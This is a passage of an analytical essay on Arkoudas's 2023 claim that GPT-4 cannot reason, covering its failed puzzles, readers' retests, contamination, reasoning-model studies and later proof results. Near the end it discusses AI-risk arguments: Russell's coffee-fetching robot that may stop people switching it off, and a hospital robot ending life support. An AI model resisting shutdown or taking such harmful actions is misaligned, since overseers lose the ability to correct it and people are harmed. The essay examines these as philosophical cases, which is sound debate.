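Arkoudas found that throughout the conversations GPT-4 contradicted itself and repeated errors after he had corrected them. The repetition is clearest in a problem where he asked how many subsets of a set of eleven even numbers add up to 37. None do, because even numbers cannot have an odd sum. GPT-4 answered four and listed subsets containing 9, 21, 27 and 35, which are not in the set. It kept including the number 1 through several corrections. When it finally used only numbers from the set, it offered three subsets with sums of 36, 36 and 38.

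In another problem, Tom and Nancy commute to work. The constraints entail that Nancy arrived between 8:40 and 8:50 and Tom between 9:00 and 9:10. GPT-4 put both arrivals between 8:50 and 9:00. Arkoudas offered a counterexample in which Tom leaves at 8:30 and Nancy arrives at 8:45. GPT-4 rejected the counterexample because it calculated 8:45 as half an hour after 8:30.

GPT-4 sometimes corrected its mistakes when challenged. In one answer, it wrote that the joint entropy of several random variables, a measure of their combined uncertainty, can exceed the sum of their separate entropies, although the same answer contained the inequality that rules this out. When Arkoudas put the claim and the inequality side by side, GPT-4 corrected itself.

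He also credits it with withdrawing a false claim about relations, which are sets of ordered pairs. The domain of a relation is the set of first members of its pairs. GPT-4 had "proved" that the domain of the overlap of two relations is always the overlap of their domains. After a correction it called the claim false, but only because its proof had failed, which does not show that the claim is false. That requires a counterexample, such as {(1, 2)} and {(1, 3)}. Both domains contain 1, but the relations have no pair in common.

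GPT-4's earlier mistakes stayed in the text it was continuing, so ten wrong replies in one conversation should not be counted as ten separate failures. They are good evidence that GPT-4 recovered poorly from error, but weaker evidence of how often it would have gone wrong from a fresh start.

### Readers retry the problems

The preprint drew quick responses. *LLMs can't reason?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reported that its author's much more limited experiments generally agreed with Arkoudas. However, a user of the forum Hacker News, owenversteeg, retried six problems on the ChatGPT website and reported that GPT-4 solved five: Mable; Tom and Nancy; entropy; a puzzle about coloured blocks; and a question about whether Boston is to the left or right of someone in South Dakota who faces Texas.

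The sixth problem was a version of the Wason selection task. Seven cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other, show 50, 16, red, yellow, 23, green and 30. GPT-4 had to say which cards must be turned over to test the rule that a card showing a multiple of 4 has yellow on its other side. The answer is 16, red and green, because only a multiple of 4 paired with another colour could break the rule. GPT-4 chose 16, yellow, 50 and 30 when Arkoudas tested it, and it also failed when owenversteeg did. owenversteeg objected that "showing" might refer only to the sides facing up. On that reading 16 alone is enough, so the answer Arkoudas received was wrong on both readings.

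owenversteeg suspected that Arkoudas had used GPT-3.5 by mistake, and reported having contacted him. No reply from Arkoudas appears in the exchange. The suspicion is hard to sustain, because other readers obtained the same kinds of failure from GPT-4. One got the wrong side for Boston. Another changed the range in a multiplication problem and got 4,076,992 for 1728 × 2359, which is 4,076,352. A third asked about Mable and received the answer that there was no information about her condition at noon. After that reader added an instruction describing the model as good at reasoning, it answered that she was probably alive.

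A more likely explanation is that people were testing different versions of GPT-4. Arkoudas submitted the first version of the preprint on 21 July 2023, so his conversations probably took place in the preceding four months. During that time OpenAI offered programmers two fixed versions of GPT-4, dated March and June, and several Hacker News readers said it kept changing the one on its website. Arkoudas didn't say which version he used, and owenversteeg used the website, so nobody can now be sure of rerunning either test on the same model.

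owenversteeg also published the questions without GPT-4's answers, so readers cannot check whether the five successes came with the sound explanations that Arkoudas required.

GPT-4 could give different answers to the same prompt, so chance also affects the results. Arkoudas acknowledged this and wrote that the errors "tend to be robust", but gave no counts. The Hacker News reader benlivengood repeated one of the original problems, in which GPT-4 had reported 28 negation signs in front of a letter when there were 27. benlivengood reworded the question to ask whether the number was odd or even, and ran it in ten new sessions. GPT-4 counted 27 signs three times, 26 five times, and 24 and 25 once each. Four of the ten counts were odd, so GPT-4 did no better than guessing on whether the number was odd or even.

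Another reader replied that counting symbols isn't reasoning and depends on how the model breaks text into tokens. Arkoudas had partly conceded the first point, writing that counting objects is "not necessarily a reasoning activity", though any capable reasoner has to be able to do it.

A commenter at Language Log complained that the preprint ignored known ways of getting better answers. One is self-consistency, running a question several times and taking the most common answer. This would not have corrected the result of benlivengood's ten runs, where the most common answer was 26.

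One transcript per problem is too few to estimate a failure rate for that problem, but 21 failures out of 21 are still evidence of how often GPT-4 fails across the set. If GPT-4 had an even chance of solving each problem, and the attempts were independent, it would fail all 21 about once in two million tries. With a 14 per cent chance on each, it would still fail all 21 only about 4 per cent of the time. This reasoning holds only if Arkoudas chose the problems before he saw the answers and printed his first attempt at each. He does not report doing either. If he kept problems because GPT-4 had failed them, people who retried them would tend to see better results, even with an identical model.

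Such difficulties continued after GPT-4. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, scores can still vary significantly with the wording, the available tools and the method of evaluation.

### Were the problems new?

Arkoudas argued that his approach ruled out contamination "conclusively". For at least two of the three problems worked through above, that is wrong.

Arkoudas introduced the Dreadbury puzzle as one he had made up "a while back", but it is much older than GPT-4. Paulson (1992) included it as "Problem 55" in *HOL/ex/unsolved*, a file of hard test problems for the proof system Isabelle. A comment there credits the original to Len Schubert, by way of Francis Jeffry Pelletier, who published a well-known collection of such tests, *Seventy-five problems for testing automatic theorem provers* (1986). A copy in Isabelle's public files, under the username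 clasohm, gives the whole problem in logical notation. It has the same three residents (Agatha, the butler and Charles), the same rules about hatred and wealth, and the same conclusion, that Agatha killed herself.

Arkoudas says in a footnote that the compiler problem comes from the textbook he wrote with Musser. He thought GPT-4 started its proof correctly because it had seen similar exercises.

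Contamination normally makes a problem easier, because the model can reproduce a solution from its training data. It is therefore a serious objection to a high score, but not to a failure. If GPT-4's training data included the Dreadbury solution, its performance was worse than it looked, and Arkoudas's claim to have tested it on new problems is weaker.

Contamination can cause a model to answer wrongly when a familiar problem has been changed in a small but important way. This may have happened with the altered compiler, where the textbook proof leads to the wrong verdict. Contamination could also have affected the retests, since OpenAI could in principle have trained its models on the 21 problems once the preprint was public. Some Hacker News readers suspected that it had, but others replied that this was not how OpenAI updated its models. The reader who had changed the multiplication problem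 said they had also slightly altered several others, and that GPT-4 got them all wrong.

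## What the failures were said to show about capability and risk

Whatever the retests showed, GPT-4 did make the mistakes in the printed conversations. Arkoudas concluded from them that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning", which goes well beyond saying that it reasoned badly. Step by step, his argument is this:

1. GPT-4 failed all 21 problems, most of which were elementary.
2. Its explanations revealed confusion about basic concepts, such as entailment and membership of a set, and the confusion survived repeated questioning.
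3. A person who made these mistakes, and kept making them, would not have those concepts.
4. Nobody can reason without them.
5. The same standard applies to GPT-4, so it cannot reason.

### Slips and missing competence

The comparison with people depends on the difference between a slip and a lack of competence. Competent reasoners slip when tired or careless, and promptly correct themselves. People who lack competence repeat a mistake because they don't understand what is wrong with it, and Arkoudas thought GPT-4's errors were of this kind. For instance, he asked it for a case where P(x) implies Q(x), and an object a has property P but not Q, which is impossible. GPT-4 offered one, conceded after further attempts that there might be none, and then "proved" that there was one.

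This is good evidence that GPT-4 had no firm grasp of "if ... then". The argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. Human abilities go together in familiar ways. An adult who thinks 8:45 is half an hour after 8:30 is unlikely to know the inequality for joint entropy, so an examiner can infer a lot from one bad failure about what else the person can do. Nobody had shown that an LLM's abilities go together in the same way, and Arkoudas himself credited GPT-4 with "occasional flashes of analytical brilliance".

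Arkoudas explained such successes by saying that if a person who made these errors also reasoned impeccably elsewhere, he would suspect memorization or cheating. That suspicion is fair for textbook puzzles, but if we apply it to every success, no evidence could count against the claim that a system can't reason. A problem that nobody has solved is a better test, since there is no solution to memorize.

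### Reliability, ability and the flat tyre

Arkoudas distinguished two senses in which someone might say that GPT-4 can reason. In the weak sense, it has the same working competence as an average human reasoner. In the strong sense, it reasons well enough to serve as an off-the-shelf component in science, medicine and engineering. He thought his results refuted both, but "utterly incapable" denies something weaker than either, namely that GPT-4 can reason at all. Each claim requires different evidence to refute it:

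| Claim about GPT-4 | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| It is dependable enough for engineering | A few genuine failures on ordinary problems |
| It reasons as well as an average person | Lower scores than ordinary people on a fair sample of problems |
| It can reason at all | Failure on many kinds of problem, despite fresh attempts and better instructions, with no success that memorization can't explain |

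The 21 failures are enough to refute the claim of dependability. They are weaker evidence about how GPT-4 compares with the average person, because Arkoudas did not give the problems to human subjects. If, as he insisted, most people reason poorly without training, GPT-4 could fall far short of a trained logician and still match the average. Most people fail the standard version of the Wason card task, for example. They would surely do better than GPT-4 on whether Mable was alive at noon, but he left open how the two would compare over a fair range of problems.

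Arkoudas expected critics to accuse him of cherry-picking, and replied that looking for failures is sometimes the right thing to do. Programmers do it when they debug, and scientists do it when they try to falsify a theory. If a car has a flat tyre, the buyer won't care that the other three are fine. Nobody wants a bridge that is 90 per cent likely to stand, or a sorting program that works on most inputs.

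This is a good defence of the verdict on dependability, but unreliability doesn't show a lack of ability. A student who gets half of a set of proofs wrong is unreliable but can still prove things. Selection also matters for any comparison with the average person, because comparing averages requires a representative sample.

An unreliable system can be good enough for engineering if a checker rejects its failures. Suppose each attempt independently has a one in 20 chance of producing a valid proof. In 100 attempts, the system has a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the checker will identify it. This method doesn't work for a bridge that someone has already built, or for much medical advice.

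### Complexity and planning

Arkoudas regarded most general arguments against LLM reasoning as vague. He found those from computational complexity the most compelling. An LLM runs an algorithm, and no algorithm can decide every question of entailment in a logic with "all" and "some". Many simpler logics are decidable, but the known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the problem. Logics that allow fast methods are rarely expressive enough to be useful. So no LLM, however large, will solve *every* reasoning problem.

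He then gave two replies to this argument himself. The first was that the worst case may be rare in practice, and programs that test whether a set of formulas can all be true together often succeed on very large real-world inputs. The second was that people cannot solve every such problem either. The limits on algorithms therefore leave open whether an LLM could reason as well as a trained engineer, which is the comparison that matters. Arkoudas accepted this and left the question to testing, although he thought such a system implausible.

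He was more definite that tools would not remove the need for reasoning. GPT-4 gave 1405 × 1421 as 1,996,025 instead of 1,996,505, and a calculator would have prevented the mistake. Researchers had already proposed frameworks in which an LLM divides a problem and sends each part to a suitable program. Arkoudas objected that this is circular, because deciding how to divide the problem, which programs to call and how to combine their results is planning, and planning requires reasoning. Planning is also computationally hard in general, even with a fixed set of tools. He concluded that expecting general-purpose LLMs, as then understood, to plan "with any degree of success is naive".

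He applied the same objection to logic software. An LLM would have to choose the right reasoning program, judge whether one call is enough, translate the problem into the program's notation and translate the result back. Hard problems need many such calls, and formulating each part takes skill.

Planning does require reasoning, but that would make delegation circular only if the planning were always as difficult as the work delegated. To use a calculator, a person has to recognize that a problem calls for multiplication, which is much easier than multiplying. A planner with modest ability can also use a program's error messages to revise a bad plan. Arkoudas's objection works against a system that can't reason at all, so it can't be used to show that GPT-4 was one.

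### Reasoning models and the Tower of Hanoi

In 2024 and 2025, developers introduced models trained to write out their working at length before they answer. In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested several of these models. Like Arkoudas, they distrusted benchmarks that might be in the training data, and wanted to examine the steps as well as the answers. They used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules, ran each model 25 times at each level of difficulty, and checked every move with simulators.

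One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowed to write out its working, was almost perfect with five disks and began to fail at eight. On all four puzzles, every reasoning model's accuracy fell to near zero as the puzzles got harder. Close to that point the models also wrote less working, although most were well below their length limits. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

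Sceptics welcomed these results. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took them as further evidence that LLMs can't reliably reason beyond the kinds of problem they were trained on.

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections is decisive for some cases of the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Shojaee and colleagues included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition that N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The objection doesn't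 apply to three pairs with a boat for two, who can cross in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong on that case after about four moves.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi test measured how much a model would write. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Most models failed before reaching nine disks, so the limit can't be why they failed. Lawsen suggested that they cut their answers short, and cited one model's output that said so. Cutting answers short doesn't explain the wrong moves, however. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude's first error often came at around move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with 12.

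Accumulated small errors could explain part of the collapse. If a model gets each token right 99.9 per cent of the time, and one error ruins the answer, its chance of correctly listing all 255 moves for eight disks is about 8 per cent. A person copying out thousands of digits would have a similar problem.

When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded. Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics, and because the program is a standard textbook exercise, the models may have remembered it. Even so, this is the kind of delegation that Arkoudas called circular. The models could write down the method, and a computer could then carry out its 32,767 moves without error.

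### What changed in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The Lean version was ready the day after the models found the proof.

The models could not have memorized a solution, because none existed, or picked one from a list of options, because a proof has to justify every step. This meets the standard Arkoudas set in 2023, deriving the right answer for the right reasons. It overturns his view that robust reasoning by LLMs was implausible. It also overturns his dismissal of their prospects as planners, since finding a long proof requires deciding which intermediate results to aim for. It doesn't refute what he wrote about GPT-4,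 a different and much older model.

One proof does not establish how often the models succeed. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a result more relevant to dependability. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. For a library used with one family of chips, the proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such work used to take experts years; the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

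Arkoudas drew three conclusions from GPT-4's failures. The first was that using generative AI in software development for anything beyond tedious tasks carries serious risks. His example of a question that requires real reasoning was how to make sure that a program's outputs are correct. Claude has now answered questions of that kind for working software. The warning still applies to code that nobody has verified, and even a verified program is guaranteed to have only the properties that someone chose to prove.

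His second conclusion was that if LLMs continued to improve at reasoning, rigorous proof checking would probably become more important, because people would need grounds for confidence in the results. He suggested that LLMs could write their reasoning in a formal language, or that developers could train other LLMs to check reasoning in ordinary prose. The Lean proof and the library proofs both use a formal language, and so far his forecast has held up very well. The 2026 paper in which Arkoudas and Batzoglou define NDL also presents a test of LLMs' reasoning based on proofs.

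Proof checking also helps with a problem that Arkoudas's demand for explanations did not account for. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a growing body of research casts doubt on whether the reasoning a model writes out faithfully represents how it reached its answer. If it doesn't, asking a model to explain itself, as Arkoudas did, may reveal little about how it got there. But a checked proof is valid whether or not it records how the model found it.

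### Was protection premature?

Arkoudas's third conclusion, in 2023, was that scenarios in which a rogue AI subjugates humankind are far-fetched "to the point of absurdity". He took the same view of scenarios in which people use AI for sinister purposes. His main reason was GPT-4's incompetence, shown for example by its wrong answer about which side Boston was on. When the most advanced AI can't tell left from right, he argued, it is "comically premature" to create policies and institutions to protect humanity from it "or its descendants". He added that, at worst, doing so takes time and money away from more pressing problems.

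This was a reasonable judgement about GPT-4 acting alone, since a system that can't keep track of four tasks is not going to outwit a government. The inference fails for GPT-4's successors, because their abilities depend on how fast the technology improves, which a test of one model can't measure. Arkoudas himself had "little doubt" that LLMs would get better in the near future. Just over three years later, models were proving open conjectures. Institutions can easily take that long to set up, so waiting until a system is visibly capable may mean acting too late.

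It also assumes that a system has to be generally competent before it can do harm. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can ignore the model's bad suggestions and test the promising ones on the target computer, so a few good answers may be enough.

Arkoudas could reply that improvement alone does not make a catastrophe likely, and that money spent on remote dangers would still be better spent elsewhere. But that argument would depend on probabilities and costs, so GPT-4's confusion of left and right would no longer be enough to settle it.

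### Desires and causal powers

In a footnote, Arkoudas gave a second reason, which would apply even to a superhuman AI. He wrote that LLMs have no desires, beliefs or other mental states, so they don't want anything, including power. In his view, only brains, or systems with the same *causal powers* as brains, can produce genuine mental states, and digital computers running neural networks don't have those powers. He compared thinking otherwise to expecting a laptop to get wet when it simulates a hurricane. He also borrowed the psychologist Steven Pinker's comparison with aeroplanes, which now fly better than birds but don't swoop down to catch rabbits.

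The argument is the philosopher John Searle's, though Arkoudas doesn't cite him there. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, in a room, following written rules for answering Chinese messages. The answers might be perfect, but the person wouldn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to produce *intentionality*, the property by which a thought or desire is about something. Brains do produce it, so he argued that a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, which no program could supply by itself. The hurricane example also resembles one of Searle's, in which a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched.

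Arkoudas knew this debate well. *Philosophical foundations* (Arkoudas and Bringsjord, 2014), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook of AI, discusses Searle's room as one of the main philosophical criticisms of strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. The chapter also provisionally defines AI as building artifacts that display *behaviour* people consider intelligent. By that definition, engineers could succeed completely without making anything that has desires.

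This matters because arguments about rogue AI are also about behaviour. They require a system that selects actions likely to bring about some result and adjusts when something gets in the way. A guided missile does this without wanting to hit anything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. If it picks whatever actions make success most likely, it may prevent people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Similarly, in Arkoudas's own hospital example, the robot under code J\* would end life support without malice, because it had a proof.

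The hurricane comparison fails for a similar reason. Simulated rain stays inside the computer, but an LLM connected to a bank account would transfer real money, regardless of its inner life. The argument also doesn't apply to human misuse, where the criminal supplies the desires. Arkoudas seems to have recognized this, since he limits the footnote to scenarios in which the AI itself goes rogue.

He could respond that a missile has a target because engineers gave it one, and that Russell's robot pursues its task single-mindedly because Russell stipulates that it does. We need evidence to show whether training gives an LLM a stable goal that it would pursue in new situations and against opposition. Pinker's example of aeroplanes illustrates this well, since greater ability doesn't by itself bring a predator's aims.

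But anyone who makes this reply has to give up the appeal to causal powers, because experiments on behaviour could then decide the question. Arkoudas was already willing to judge an LLM's reasoning by the solutions it produced. If what a system does is enough for it to count as reasoning, he would need to explain why it is not also enough for the system to have the kind of goal that makes a machine dangerous.
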